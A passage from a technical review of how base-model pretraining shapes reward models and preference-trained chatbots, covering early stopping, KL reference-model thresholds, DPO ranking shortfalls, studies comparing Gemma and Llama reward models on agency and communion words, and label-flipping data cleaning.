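The proof splits the network's error into two parts, the distance from its outputs to the true labels and the distance from the true labels to the recorded ones. Li and colleagues show that the first part lies along directions in which training reduces error quickly, and the second along directions in which it does so slowly. Correct labels within a cluster all move the network's outputs in the same direction, but the network can fit a wrong label only by treating one input differently from its close neighbours. They also prove that fitting a wrong label takes the network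 far from its starting weights. If two inputs are ε₀ apart, making their outputs differ by δ requires moving the weights by an amount that grows in proportion to δ/ε₀.

Real networks behave similarly. Li and colleagues replaced half the labels in a set of handwritten digits with random ones, and a network whose training stopped early still agreed with the true labels on nearly 100% of the training images. After 200 passes through the data, it had fitted the random labels as well, and its accuracy on new images had dropped. Because the random labels were spread across ten digits, the correct digit remained by far the most common label for images of each digit. A preference label has only two possible values, so reversing half of them would leave no majority to recover. Fast directions were also scarce. For 10,000 photographs of aeroplanes and cars, only 10 to 20 directions had a singular value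 (the square root of λ) above a tenth of the largest.

The same theorem explains how early stopping can suppress a real preference. Suppose a dataset contains 100 pairs of answers to practical questions. In 90 of them, raters chose the more thorough answer. In the other ten, the user had mentioned being in a hurry, and raters chose the shorter one. If the base model clearly represents the user's hurry, the ten pairs form a separate small cluster, and the network can learn them, though slowly because they are few. If the base model barely represents it, the ten pairs fall inside the large cluster but have the opposite label, which is exactly how the theorem describes corrupted labels. A network whose training stops early will then favour the thorough answer in all 100 cases.

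The proof doesn't depend on why a label disagrees with its neighbours. The representation determines which pairs are neighbours, so it also determines which labels training treats as noise. Li and colleagues' network has fixed input vectors and random initial weights, so applying the theorem to a pretrained reward model is an analogy. But the mechanism, that isolated exceptions take longer to fit than shared patterns, doesn't depend on those details.

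Early stopping does not protect against rating errors that follow a pattern the network learns quickly. If tired raters tend to click the longer answer, their errors all favor length, which the base model represents well. The network would learn those errors early and might fail to learn the ten careful judgments about users in a hurry.

### Pretrained weights as a formal prior

Learning speed favours the starting point, but nobody chooses how strongly. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues made this an explicit choice by building a prior for image classifiers. They continued pretraining with a modified learning rate and recorded the weights along the way. They used the average of these weights, μ, as the centre of a normal distribution and calculated its covariance matrix, Σ, from their spread. Σ describes how far the weights can move in each direction while the network still does well on the pretraining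 task. Building the prior takes about as much compute as 30 passes of pretraining, but developers can reuse it for any number of new tasks.

Training on the new task then adds a penalty to the loss,

(w − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (w − μ) / 2κ,

where w is the current weights and κ is the factor by which the developer widens the prior. Moving the weights is cheap in directions where the pretraining task tolerated movement and expensive elsewhere. This helps only if the new task tolerates movement in the same directions. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues checked this by nudging the weights along the prior's widest directions, and found that the loss on the new task rose much less than it did for random nudges. Any newly added layer gets an ordinary prior centred on zero.

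The factor κ widens the posterior so that certainty gained in pretraining doesn't carry over to the new task. The posterior narrows as pretraining data accumulate, so without this widening, more data from a different task would make the model harder to teach. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues chose κ by trying a range of values and keeping the one that worked best on held-out examples of the new task.

Widening a normal prior on the margin divides by κ the number of unanimous labels needed to overturn the prior's leaning. With κ = 4, the leaning that took 32 labels to overturn in the earlier example would take 8.

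Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues reported that, with 1,000 labelled images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the prior cut the error rate from 36% to 27%. The advantage was greatest for medium-sized training sets and shrank once labels were plentiful. Harvey, Petrov and Hughes (2024), in *Transfer Learning with Informative Priors*, repeated the comparison and found that most of the gain came from a weak baseline. In their runs, ordinary fine-tuning from the same pretrained weights had an error rate of about 19%, and the prior reduced it to 16.5%. They think their baseline did better probably because they tuned it as carefully as the new method. They also fixed a bug in the original code that scaled one part of the covariance by κ² instead of κ.

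The benefit varied between datasets. With between 5 and 300 images per class, Harvey and colleagues found little or no gain on flowers and skin lesions, 1.5 to 3 points on CIFAR-10 and pets, and over 8 points on aircraft models. For aircraft, 1,000 labelled images gave 40.6% accuracy with ordinary fine-tuning and 50.9% with the full prior. A much simpler prior, which penalizes the squared distance from the pretrained weights equally in every direction, reached 51.3%. With only one image per class, both priors did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on pets, perhaps because there were too few images to choose κ well.

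All these tests used images, so their conclusions may not carry over to preference labels. The best value of κ indicates how far a model should move from its pretrained weights to predict the new labels well, but a single κ applies to the whole network. If pretraining helps with grammar and factual accuracy but misleads on one question of values, the best κ on held-out labels will mostly reflect grammar and factual accuracy. Some reward-model methods penalize changes in the network's internal representation instead of its weights, and a single penalty strength has the same limitation.

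### The reference model and the majority it takes to overrule it

Chatbot training usually penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point, the reference model. Reinforcement learning does this explicitly by maximizing the chatbot's average reward minus β times its KL divergence from the reference model. The KL divergence is the average, over the chatbot's own answers, of the logarithm of the ratio of the chatbot's probability of giving an answer to the reference model's. DPO includes the same penalty implicitly. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes work that interprets this training as Bayesian inference with the base model as the prior, and warns that the base model's biases can persist through it. The reference model is a probability distribution over answers, so it can be a prior in a more literal sense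 than pretrained weights can.

The chatbot that maximizes this objective gives an answer y with a probability proportional to π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β), where π_ref is the reference model's probability and r the reward. Suppose a share p of raters prefer answer A to answer B. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between the rewards is log[p/(1 − p)]. Dividing the probability of A by that of B gives a result that Chen and colleagues state as a theorem:

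π(A)/π(B) = [π_ref(A)/π_ref(B)] × [p/(1 − p)]^(1/β).

The reference model gives the initial odds, which are then multiplied by the raters' odds raised to the power 1/β. With β = 0.1, the raters' preference counts as much as ten independent pieces of evidence, each with those odds.

Let c be the logarithm of π_ref(B)/π_ref(A), so that a positive c means that the reference model leans against the raters' choice. Taking logarithms, the trained chatbot favours A only if log[p/(1 − p)] is greater than βc, which is the same as

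p > σ(βc).

A simple majority is enough only if the reference model is neutral. The table shows the share of raters needed to overrule it.

| Reference log-ratio c | How many times likelier the reference model makes B | Share needed, β = 0.01 | Share needed, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 50.2% | 52.5% |
| 10 | 22,000 | 52.5% | 73.1% |
| 50 | 5 × 10²¹ | 62.2% | 99.3% |
| 400 | 5 × 10¹⁷³ | 98.2% | over 99.99% |

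Suppose the reference model answers "Love" 90% of the time and "The universe" 0.1% of the time. Then c is 6.8, and with β = 0.1, 66% of raters must prefer "The universe" for it to become the more common answer. With the seven votes out of ten from the earlier example, the finished chatbot would say "The universe" about five times as often as "Love". With 65%, "Love" would still be more common.

Log-ratios of 50 or more are easy to reach with long answers, because each additional token multiplies an answer's probability by a number below one. If that number averages 0.6, an extra 100 tokens produce a log-ratio of 51 against the longer answer from length alone. A large c therefore often reflects length rather than a leaning about values.

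Once a majority passes the threshold, the formula exaggerates it. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, derive the same optimum and note that β is usually between 0.01 and 0.1. With a neutral reference model and β = 0.1, an answer that 80% of people prefer appears 99.9999% of the time. Slocum and colleagues attribute this to the KL penalty controlling both how close the chatbot stays to the reference model and how varied its answers are, so they give each its own weight. It follows from their formula that the weight on variety doesn't affect the threshold σ(βc), only how strongly the chatbot favors the winning answer. In the example above, with β still 0.1 and the weight on variety set to 1, the chatbot would say "The universe" 54% of the time when choosing between the two answers.

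Slocum and colleagues got their best results with a weight between the usual setting and the one that reproduces the raters' proportions. They suggest that noisy labels may be the reason, since exaggerating the majority preference also reduces the effect of random errors. Raters disagree on 37% of the pairs in the dataset they used, HH-RLHF, and Slocum and colleagues cite work that attributes much of this to chance. Exaggerating the majority preference also reduces the effect of any sincere disagreement.

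*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) examines reference models that are split 99 to 1 between two answers, and calls the resulting loss of minority opinions "preference collapse". How serious this is depends heavily on β. If β is 1, 99% of raters would have to disagree with the reference model to overturn its preference, the same share the model itself gives its preferred answer. If β is 0.1, 61% is enough.

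### Rankings that training leaves uncorrected

The threshold describes a chatbot that has reached the optimum, and real training stops well before that. Chen and colleagues' other main theorem gives the loss that DPO must get below on a pair before the chatbot makes the raters' choice, A, likelier than B. The DPO margin for A is β times the chatbot's current log-ratio in favour of A, plus βc. A is likelier than B only when that log-ratio is above zero, which means the margin must exceed βc or, equivalently, the loss on the pair must be below −log σ(βc).

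Every pair starts with a margin of zero and a loss of 0.693. With β = 0.1, if the reference model favors the rejected response by a log-probability gap of c = 10, the loss has to fall to 0.313 before the model ranks the pair correctly. With c = 50, it has to fall to 0.007, and by then the weight on the pair's gradient has also fallen, from 0.5 to 0.007. Because DPO measures improvement relative to the reference model, its updates shrink as the model improves on a pair, even if the ranking is still wrong.

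Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF and followed 1,000 training pairs. They report that when the loss on held-out data was lowest, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. The loss fell mostly because margins widened on pairs that were already ranked correctly. In the hardest example for Pythia, a user asking about VPN services thanked the assistant for a suggestion, and raters preferred a long paragraph of further advice to the reply "You're welcome." The log-ratio against their choice was 458. The loss on the pair ended at 3.05, far above its starting value, so training had made the paragraph even less likely relative to the short reply.

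Public chatbots show the same shortfall. On pairs with votes from four raters each, Zephyr 7B, a chatbot trained with DPO, gave the preferred answer the higher probability in 42% of cases, or 54% after adjusting for length. Chen and colleagues calculate that a perfectly trained version would have reached 90–100%, or 86–100% with the adjustment, depending on β. These ideal figures are probably too high, because the calculation treats four unanimous votes as a 99.9% majority, and four votes can't establish a majority that large. Even so, the gap is too wide for the penalty alone to explain. Most of these rankings would change if training reached its optimum, so the shortfall comes largely from stopping before then.

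The findings concern which answer a chatbot is more likely to write, and Chen and colleagues caution that this differs from the accuracy of a reward model. For example, a DPO model with β = 0.1, c = 10 and a margin of 0.5 has an implicit reward that agrees with the raters, but it is still about 150 times as likely to write the answer they rejected. An ordinary reward model has no reference model in its loss, so the threshold σ(βc) doesn't limit what it can learn. The threshold applies later, to the chatbot trained on the reward model's scores, so that chatbot can keep the base model's leaning even if the reward model learned the preference correctly.

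Chen and colleagues varied how tightly DPO ties a chatbot to its reference model by changing the weight of the reference model's log-ratio in the loss. While the chatbot stayed close to its starting weights, better rankings went together with answers that a GPT-4 judge preferred more often. Further away, the rankings kept improving but the answers got worse. They suspect that pushing the margins between preferred and rejected answers too far damages the writing ability that the model gained in pretraining.

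Because wrong rankings are hard to correct, *FocalPO* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives less weight to labels that contradict the model's ranking. It multiplies the DPO loss on each pair by a small power of the probability that the model gives to the label. With the paper's setting, a contrary label has a pull of 0.64 at a margin of 4 and 0.40 at a margin of 8, compared with 0.98 and 1.00 under plain DPO. After one pass of training, FocalPO raised a Llama 3 model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 48.2% with DPO to 54.7%, and a Mistral model's from 20.6% to 22.5%. Giving extra weight to contrary labels did worse than plain DPO.

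This is evidence that discounting contrary labels can improve benchmark scores, but models, not people, labelled the training pairs (GPT-4 or a reward model) and judged the answers (GPT-4 Turbo). Liu and colleagues also identify wrongly ranked pairs by the DPO margin, which starts at zero for every pair, whereas Chen and colleagues use the chatbot's probabilities. The pairs that FocalPO discounts may therefore differ from those that DPO fails to correct.

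How often a dataset compares each pair of answers also affects which answer DPO favors. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives a small example with three answers, whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0, and a model with a single adjustable weight. In this model, raising the probability of the first answer always lowers that of the second, which is the best. When the data contained 50 comparisons of the first and third answers and 5 of each other pair, DPO gave the best answer a probability of 21%, the lowest of the three. With ten comparisons of each pair, DPO gave the best answer the highest probability, 48%.

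## What reward models inherit from their base models

If training leaves much of a network near its starting point, two reward models with different base models should disagree in ways that reflect those bases, even when their developers used the same labels. Researchers have tested this in existing public models and in pairs of models they trained for the purpose.

### Scoring every one-word answer

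A reward model can score any text, so a researcher can rank every possible answer of a fixed length. In 2025, Christian and colleagues did this for ten public reward models with the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They scored every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer, about 256,000 tokens for the models built on Gemma and 128,000 for those built on Llama 3. Each extra token multiplies the number of candidates, so a complete search of longer answers would have been impractical.

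Two of the ten models came from one developer, who had used the same preference data for both. The model built on Gemma scored "LOVE" highest, and the one built on Llama scored "freedom" highest. Christian and colleagues then calculated how closely each pair of models agreed in ranking the tokens. Whether two models shared a base explained 27% of the variance in agreement.

That figure overstates the evidence from the ten models. Christian and colleagues added three other factors to the regression: developer, size and position on RewardBench, a public leaderboard that tests whether reward models pick the better of two answers. Leaderboard position then accounted for nearly all the explained variance, and the base model's effect was not significant at the usual 5% level (p < 0.10). A stepwise regression kept the base model, but with a coefficient of 0.05, against 0.69 for leaderboard position.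 The two factors are hard to separate in this sample because three of the four Gemma models ranked second, third and fifth, while all six Llama models ranked between tenth and twentieth.

The search also found a possible trace of pretraining shared across the models. Among words of similar emotional tone, common English words scored higher than rare ones. The difference was significant in five of the ten models when the question asked for the greatest thing ever, and in eight when it asked for the worst. Base models give common words a higher probability, and Christian and colleagues suspect that this partly carries over into the scores.

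### Agency and communion

The 2026 study by Christian and colleagues replaced single striking words with word lists that psychologists had compiled and validated. The main list covers the "Big Two" dimensions of social psychology, agency and communion. Agency words, such as "freedom", "success" and "ability", concern a person's own goals, and communion words, such as "love", "family" and "friendship", concern relationships. A second list, the Moral Foundations Dictionary, covers care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. To save computation, this part of the study scored only the listed words, 263 from the first list and 2,040 from the second.

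The study put 54 questions to ten leading reward models from RewardBench, four built on Gemma 2 and six on Llama 3. Half the questions asked for the best thing and half for the worst. Each half used every combination of three adjectives, three endings ("ever", "of all time", "in the world") and three ways of requesting a single word. Using many wordings rules out a result that depends on one particular phrasing, but the questions don't cover a range of values because they all reword one question or its opposite.

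On the positive questions, the Llama models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did, and communion words lower. Both differences reversed on the negative questions, as expected if the scores reflect what a model treats as good and not just which words it scores highly in any context. The differences had a Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43, so the averages were about 0.4 standard deviations apart. If two distributions that far apart are normal, a random draw from the higher one beats a random draw from the lower one about 61% of the time.

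The Llama models lean toward agency words only relative to the Gemma models. In a search of the full vocabulary, the ten highest-scoring tokens for a Gemma model included an average of 5 communion words and no agency words. For a Llama model, the averages were 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, so communion words were still more common.

The results for moral foundations were less consistent. On positive questions, Llama models ranked authority and fairness words higher, and Gemma models ranked care, loyalty and sanctity words higher. Only the difference for care reversed on the negative questions. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same family ranked the words higher whether the question asked for the best thing or the worst, which suggests a general tendency to score those words highly more than an evaluation of them as good.

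Model size might also have contributed to these results. Three of the four Gemma models have 27 billion parameters, and none of the Llama models has more than 8 billion. Settling this required examining the base models and comparing training runs under matched conditions.

### The same leaning before reward training

Christian and colleagues first took the 82 nouns from the Big Two list that are single tokens in both vocabularies, and ranked them by the log-probability that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave each as an answer. Both the pretrained versions and the instruction-tuned versions, which developers had further trained to follow requests, showed the same pattern as the reward models, including its reversal on negative questions. The leaning therefore predates both the preference labels and the instruction tuning.

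They also compared the two models over the whole shared vocabulary. The formula for the optimal chatbot, π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β), also works backwards. Given any two language models, one can treat the second as the result of training the first on some reward, and that reward is β times the log-ratio of their probabilities, plus a constant. The raw log-ratio is a poor guide in practice because it is largest for tokens that neither model would ever write. Christian and colleagues therefore weighted it by the average of the two probabilities:

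score = ½(p + q) × (log q − log p),

where p is Gemma's probability for a token and q is Llama's. A junk token that goes from a probability of 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁹ has a log-ratio of 6.9 but a score of only about 0.000000003. A token that goes from 0.1 to 0.4 has a log-ratio of 1.4 and a score of 0.35.

For the question about the greatest thing ever, "Freedom" scored highest among 85,517 tokens. "Love" scored second lowest, just above a pair of asterisks that Gemma uses for bold type. Christian and colleagues repeated the comparison for all 21 pairings of instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models with Llama 3 models of up to 70 billion parameters. "Freedom" scored above "Love" every time, and the gap generally widened with model size. Size alone is therefore unlikely to have produced the difference between the reward models.

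Some of a pretrained model's leanings do not carry over to the reward model. In the 2025 study, Christian and colleagues noted that "God", "Pizza" and "Chocolate" were among the likeliest answers from purely pretrained Gemma models, but not among those from the instruction-tuned versions or the reward models.

### Matched training runs

In the controlled experiment, Christian and colleagues trained reward models from the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B with identical labels, settings and loss. They trained one model from each base on the 77,000 pairs in Skywork v0.2, and others on subsets of 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from a separate collection, Unified Feedback. Every 1,000 steps, they saved a copy of each model and ran the full token search on it.

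In the Skywork runs, the gap between the Gemma and Llama models' agency and communion rankings narrowed until about a third of the way through training, then stabilized without closing. Each model moved towards the other. The Gemma model raised its score for "choice" and lowered its scores for "neighbors" and "volunteers", while the Llama model raised "marriages" and "families" and lowered "accuracy". The first saved copy had already trained on 16,000 labels, so the study doesn't show how wide the gap was before that.

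By step 4,000 of 9,578, the Llama model ordered about 87% of token pairs as it would at the end of training, and the Gemma model about 92%. This early plateau fits the previous section's account of fast and slow directions.

With more data, the gap at the end of training was smaller. Christian and colleagues estimate that mitigating the difference between these two bases takes roughly 100,000 preference pairs or more, and they found that the choice of dataset made little difference. The estimate is rough because each combination of base, dataset and quantity is represented by one trained model, so there is no measure of how much the gap would vary between repeated runs. Every model also made two passes through its data, so those with more pairs trained for longer, about 13,000 steps for the largest subset and 1,600 for the smallest. The effect of more labels therefore can't be separated from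 that of more training. The estimate is also hard to reconcile with the Skywork runs, where the gap stopped narrowing after about 50,000 labels, before the models had finished their first pass.

A reward model built on a third base model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B, leaned towards communion even more than the Gemma model did. Its gap from the Llama model didn't narrow during training on Skywork and may have widened slightly. The gap also remained after training on 106,000 pairs of Unified Feedback. If the gap did widen on Skywork, differing priors can't fully explain it, and the networks must also have generalized differently from the same labels.

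Relative to the amount of training data, the largest gap in agency and communion was between two public models called Generalizable Reward Models, one built on Gemma and one on Llama. The gap was still large after training on more than 630,000 pairs. These models keep the base model's text-predicting layer, and their training includes a penalty that preserves the ability to generate text. Christian and colleagues think this penalty may also preserve the base model's leaning, but they haven't tested this by training the same models without it. The two models that put "LOVE" and "freedom" first in 2025 belong to the same family.

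### Questions the labels barely touch

None of these runs shows a reward model contradicting its raters' labels. People who compare chatbot answers mostly judge explanations, code, advice and refusals, so few of their labels are likely to bear on whether freedom is greater than love. A model trained without relevant labels still has to score both words, and it can only extrapolate from the rest of its training. It can therefore keep the base model's leaning without discounting any rater's judgment.

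The two analysts from the first section, whose priors are worth 10 and 100 votes, give the same estimate before any votes arrive, so an observer who sees only their estimates can't tell whose prior is stronger. Similarly, a leaning that lasts through 77,000 labels could be very weak if hardly any of the labels concern it. The figure of 100,000 pairs is therefore not a prior sample size. If one label in a thousand concerned agency and communion, 100,000 pairs would contain only a hundred relevant judgments.

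A side experiment in the same study suggests that the leaning is easy to change with direct evidence. To check their scoring formula on a model with a known change in values, Christian and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B on 360 examples that answered questions like "What is the greatest thing ever?" with one of ten authority words, such as "obedience" or "hierarchy". Afterwards the model answered every reworded question they had held back with one of the ten words. This shows that a base model's top answer to this question isn't fixed, but the number 360 doesn't carry over to preference labels, because the model was a chatbot learning to copy answers over 50 passes, which is far more intensive than normal reward training.

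Measuring how resistant a reward model's leaning is to change requires training on a known number of labels that directly contradict it. Matched training runs with such labels can serve as a diagnostic test.

A reward model's leaning on neglected questions still matters, because a chatbot in training will move towards whatever scores well. If raters never covered a topic, the choice of base model may decide the result without anyone intending it. Comparing base models will also miss any leaning they share. In the 2025 study, Christian and colleagues found that the ten models' rankings of EloEverything items correlated with one another at 0.55 on average but with the human ranking at only 0.29 (on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). The reward models therefore differed from the site's users in some of the same ways, whichever base they had. Some of these shared differences probably came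 from preference data. "Black people" ranked around 200th among the site's users and around 6,600th among the models, and Christian and colleagues suggest that names of minority groups appear disproportionately in answers that raters rejected as unsafe.

### Pretraining seeds and fine-tuning seeds

Gemma and Llama differ in their training text, architecture, size and instruction tuning, so we can't tell which of these causes a gap between them. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) removed almost all such differences by pretraining Google's T5 language model from scratch five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. The seed determined the initial weights and which part of a shared body of text the model saw. They then fine-tuned each of the five models into a reward model five times, again with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models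 per task and size.

On new examples from the same source as the training labels, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The models diverged on answers chosen for their high scores. In one test, a chatbot wrote several answers and one reward model picked the best. Reward models from other pretraining runs scored that answer markedly lower than models from the same pretraining run as the one that picked it. When choosing the best of 16 answers, two reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time. Reinforcement learning reduced agreement further, because it moved the chatbot's answers away from the kind that people had labelled.

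The labels left many judgments undetermined, and chance differences in pretraining determined them, so it would be wrong to describe these five T5 models as having learned different values. Changing the fine-tuning seed had less effect, since all five fine-tuned copies started from the same representation. These results are cleaner evidence that pretrained weights fill the gaps in preference data than the comparison of model families is. They are less informative about which preferences the weights supply, because those were close to arbitrary here, whereas the difference between Gemma and Llama recurred across sizes and versions.

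Averaging several reward models can cancel out their chance errors. Eisenstein and colleagues used reward models to pick the best of several summaries, then measured how often the pick beat a summary the chatbot wrote without selection. The pick won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an average of five that differed in fine-tuning seed, and 90% with an average of five that differed in pretraining seed. A larger reward model trained on the same preference data judged the comparisons, so it may have shared some of the smaller models' errors.

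Averaging the scores of five reward models, each built from a different pretraining run, did not remove the biases that all five shared. When a chatbot was trained for helpfulness against this average, about half of its answers were lists. Only about 8% of the answers in the preference data were lists, and raters rejected those about as often as they preferred them.

The public reward models in an average might be less varied than they look, because many are built on the same family of base models. In December 2024, about half of the top 30 entries on RewardBench were built on Llama 3 models (Ahrabian, Jandaghi et al., 2025, *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*).

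### Base models and chatbot values

The base model also leaves a mark on chatbots that go through preference training. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, gave chatbots a task from research on politeness. A speaker has tasted a friend's cake and privately rates it between one and five stars. The chatbot chooses what the speaker would say from eight remarks, such as "not amazing". To interpret the choices, the researchers fitted a formula that psychologists had developed for people, in which the value of a remark is

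ω_inf × U_inf + ω_soc × U_soc + ω_pre × U_pre.

The three utilities stand for telling the truth about the cake, making the friend feel good, and appearing to strike a certain balance between honesty and kindness. The fitting estimates the weights ω.

Murthy and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on two preference datasets with two methods, DPO and PPO (a standard reinforcement learning algorithm), and measured the weights on values such as truth and kindness throughout training. The largest shifts came in the first quarter. As expected, UltraFeedback raised the weight on truth, and HH-RLHF, which emphasizes harmlessness, raised the weight on kindness. But Qwen kept a higher weight on truth than Llama with both datasets and both methods, and the two didn't converge.

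Another parameter, φ, which describes how much the speaker wants to appear honest rather than kind, was a partial exception. With PPO, it ended near 0.7 for both base models and both datasets, while with DPO, Qwen's value approached 1 and Llama's stayed lower. Every chatbot in the PPO runs learned from the scores of the same reward model, ArmoRM, which could explain the convergence. ArmoRM is built on Llama 3, so a chatbot can acquire one base model's leanings through its starting weights and another's through its reward.

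The results for Qwen also show how much a model's apparent values depend on the test. Christian and colleagues found that a Qwen reward model favoured words about relationships more than a Llama one did, whereas Murthy and colleagues found that Qwen chatbots gave less weight to a friend's feelings. The studies used different sizes of Qwen, and ranking single words is very different from commenting on a friend's bad cake. Preferences measured with one-word answers may therefore be a poor guide to how a model will judge full replies.

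### The rest of the training process

Other evidence limits how much the base model can explain. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, three of which used the same Skywork training process on different base models. They measured how often each model favoured a wrong answer suggested by the user, counting only questions it got right without a suggestion. They also measured calibration, the correlation between an answer's correctness and the level of stated confidence that the reward model scored highest. The table leaves out the fifth model, which is older and has a different architecture.

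| Training process | Base model | Sides with the user's wrong answer | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2 | Llama 3.1 8B | 31% | 0.35 |
| Skywork V2 | Qwen3 8B | 24% | 0.18 |
| Skywork V2 | Qwen3 0.6B | 43% | 0.07 |
| AllenAI | Llama 3.1 8B | 58% | 0.27 |

The two Llama models differ by 27 points on siding with the user, while the two 8B Skywork models differ by only 7. Training process and model size both mattered more than model family for this trait. On calibration, however, the two Llama models are closer to each other than the two larger Skywork models are. Each comparison rests on a single pair of models, so neither gives a general estimate of the base model's influence. Together they suggest that this influence varies a lot between traits and is probably smaller for traits that developers deliberately train for or against.

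*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and Kamath, 2025) also found that different preference algorithms gave chatbots different values, even with identical preference data. But *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) separated the effects of pretraining, fine-tuning data and random variation on cognitive biases in language models, and identified pretraining as the main cause.

Some of what a reward model inherits comes from instruction tuning. Ahrabian and colleagues trained reward models from several versions of Llama 3.1 8B with the same preference data. The reward model built on the purely pretrained version had 64.7% accuracy on RewardBench's safety questions, while the one built on Meta's instruction-tuned version had 84.6%. On ordinary chat the two were nearly equal, at 93.9% and 95.3%. Christian and colleagues also started from instruction-tuned versions, so their matched runs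 measure the combined effect of pretraining and instruction tuning.

Developers usually choose a base model by accuracy, too. Across 40 candidates, Ahrabian and colleagues found that replacing Llama 3 with the best model of similar size raised the RewardBench score by 3% to 14%. But a higher score does little to predict a reward model's values. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) compared benchmark results with behaviour on bias, safety, morality and ethical reasoning, and found only an inconsistent relationship. Some models avoided certain stereotypes while reinforcing others, and an overall bias score hid the difference.

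## Cleaning preference data with a model's own judgment

When a developer uses one reward model to clean the training data for the next, the first model's leanings can override annotators' choices. A leaning that lasts because few labels concern it doesn't have this effect. To clean the data, the developer has the model score both answers in every pair and compares the sign of the margin with the recorded choice. Where the two disagree, the developer deletes the label, gives it less weight or reverses it. This is more final than using a loss that allows for flipped labels, because a label discounted by the loss regains its influence if other labels reduce the margin, while a deleted label can't.

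The cut-off for reversing labels implies a flip rate. A cut-off at a margin of 2.2 matches the flip rate of 0.1 used earlier. Reversing every label that disagrees with the model sets the cut-off at zero, which is right only if the flip rate is 0.5, and at that rate the labels contain no information. After this reversal, every label matches the model's judgment, so the raters' choices affect the next model only through what the filtering model had already learned from them.

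### Preference strength and label flipping

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) presented an early and influential version in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*. They trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, each with the data in a different random order, and defined a label's preference strength as the models' average margin in favour of the recorded choice. About a quarter of the labels had a negative strength, even though all ten models had trained on them. Others had a strength close to zero, including one for a pair in which a user asked for help with a running routine and both answers were short follow-up questions with nearly the same meaning.

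Wang, Zheng and colleagues then sorted the labels by strength and trained a new reward model on each tenth. The two weakest tenths produced models that did worse than chance on held-out labels, and the next two produced models close to chance. Reversing the labels in the weakest fifth made them useful training data, which the researchers took as confirmation that those original labels were wrong.

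Random labels would produce the same result. Suppose a developer labels 1,000 new pairs by coin toss, then selects the 500 labels that an existing reward model disagrees with. Each of these labels is the opposite of the model's judgment, so a second model trained on them would learn the first model's preferences in reverse. If the labels were flipped, it would learn the first model's preferences. Sincere minority votes selected in this way would have the same effect. The experiment therefore shows that the ensemble's preferences predict held-out labels better than chance, but not why the weakest labels differ from those preferences.

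A comparison with GPT-4 is more informative, since GPT-4 was not one of the ten models. GPT-4 agreed with the recorded choice for 95.6% of the 500 validation labels with the highest strengths, 54.4% of a group with strengths near zero, and only 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest. Many of the labels with the lowest strengths were probably mistakes. But GPT-4 is also a language model, so it may share some of the ensemble's biases.

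However, reward models trained on the original data predicted the held-out human labels better than models trained after the suspect labels had been reversed or softened. Wang, Zheng and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to noise. But random slips can't explain it, because one rater's misclick doesn't help predict whether another rater will misclick on a different pair. A model trained on the original labels can predict new ones better only if it has learned something that recurs in them. That could be an error many raters share, such as choosing an answer for its length, or a preference that the cleaning removed.

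Cleaning did help in reinforcement learning. With reward models trained on cleaned data, training stayed stable without a KL penalty. With the others, the chatbot's divergence from its starting point rose sharply late in training. GPT-4 Turbo judged the resulting chatbots clearly less harmful than the baseline. The gain in helpfulness was smaller, and Wang, Zheng and colleagues suggest that the aims of helpfulness and harmlessness may conflict in the data. If so, some labels may have looked wrong only because they reflected the other aim.

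### Reversed labels as ground truth

*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for reducing human labelling. A general-purpose language model first labels every pair, and a reward model trained on those labels ranks the pairs by margin. People then check a small share of the labels that the reward model fits worst. The method reverses the very worst-fitting labels without anyone checking them. Repeating this until people had labelled 6% of HH-RLHF raised accuracy on test pairs from 74.7% to 89.6%. On TL;DR, a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts, labelling 7% raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%.

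Xu and colleagues made their "human" labels from the existing datasets, without new raters. They trained a reward model on all the original human labels, reversed every label that differed from the model's prediction (25% of HH-RLHF and 20% of TL;DR), and used the result as ground truth in all their experiments. The ground truth was therefore a reward model's judgment of every pair, and the 89.6% accuracy measures how closely one reward model can reproduce another's judgments. An accuracy that high would be more surprising against the original labels, since Anthropic's own researchers agreed with the crowd workers who labelled HH-RLHF only about 63% of the time.

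Xu and colleagues made the change because rating errors tend to occur among the hard pairs that their method sends to people, so leaving the errors in would have penalized the method unfairly. This reasoning holds for accidental errors, but sincere minority views would also appear among those pairs, and the same step would reverse them.

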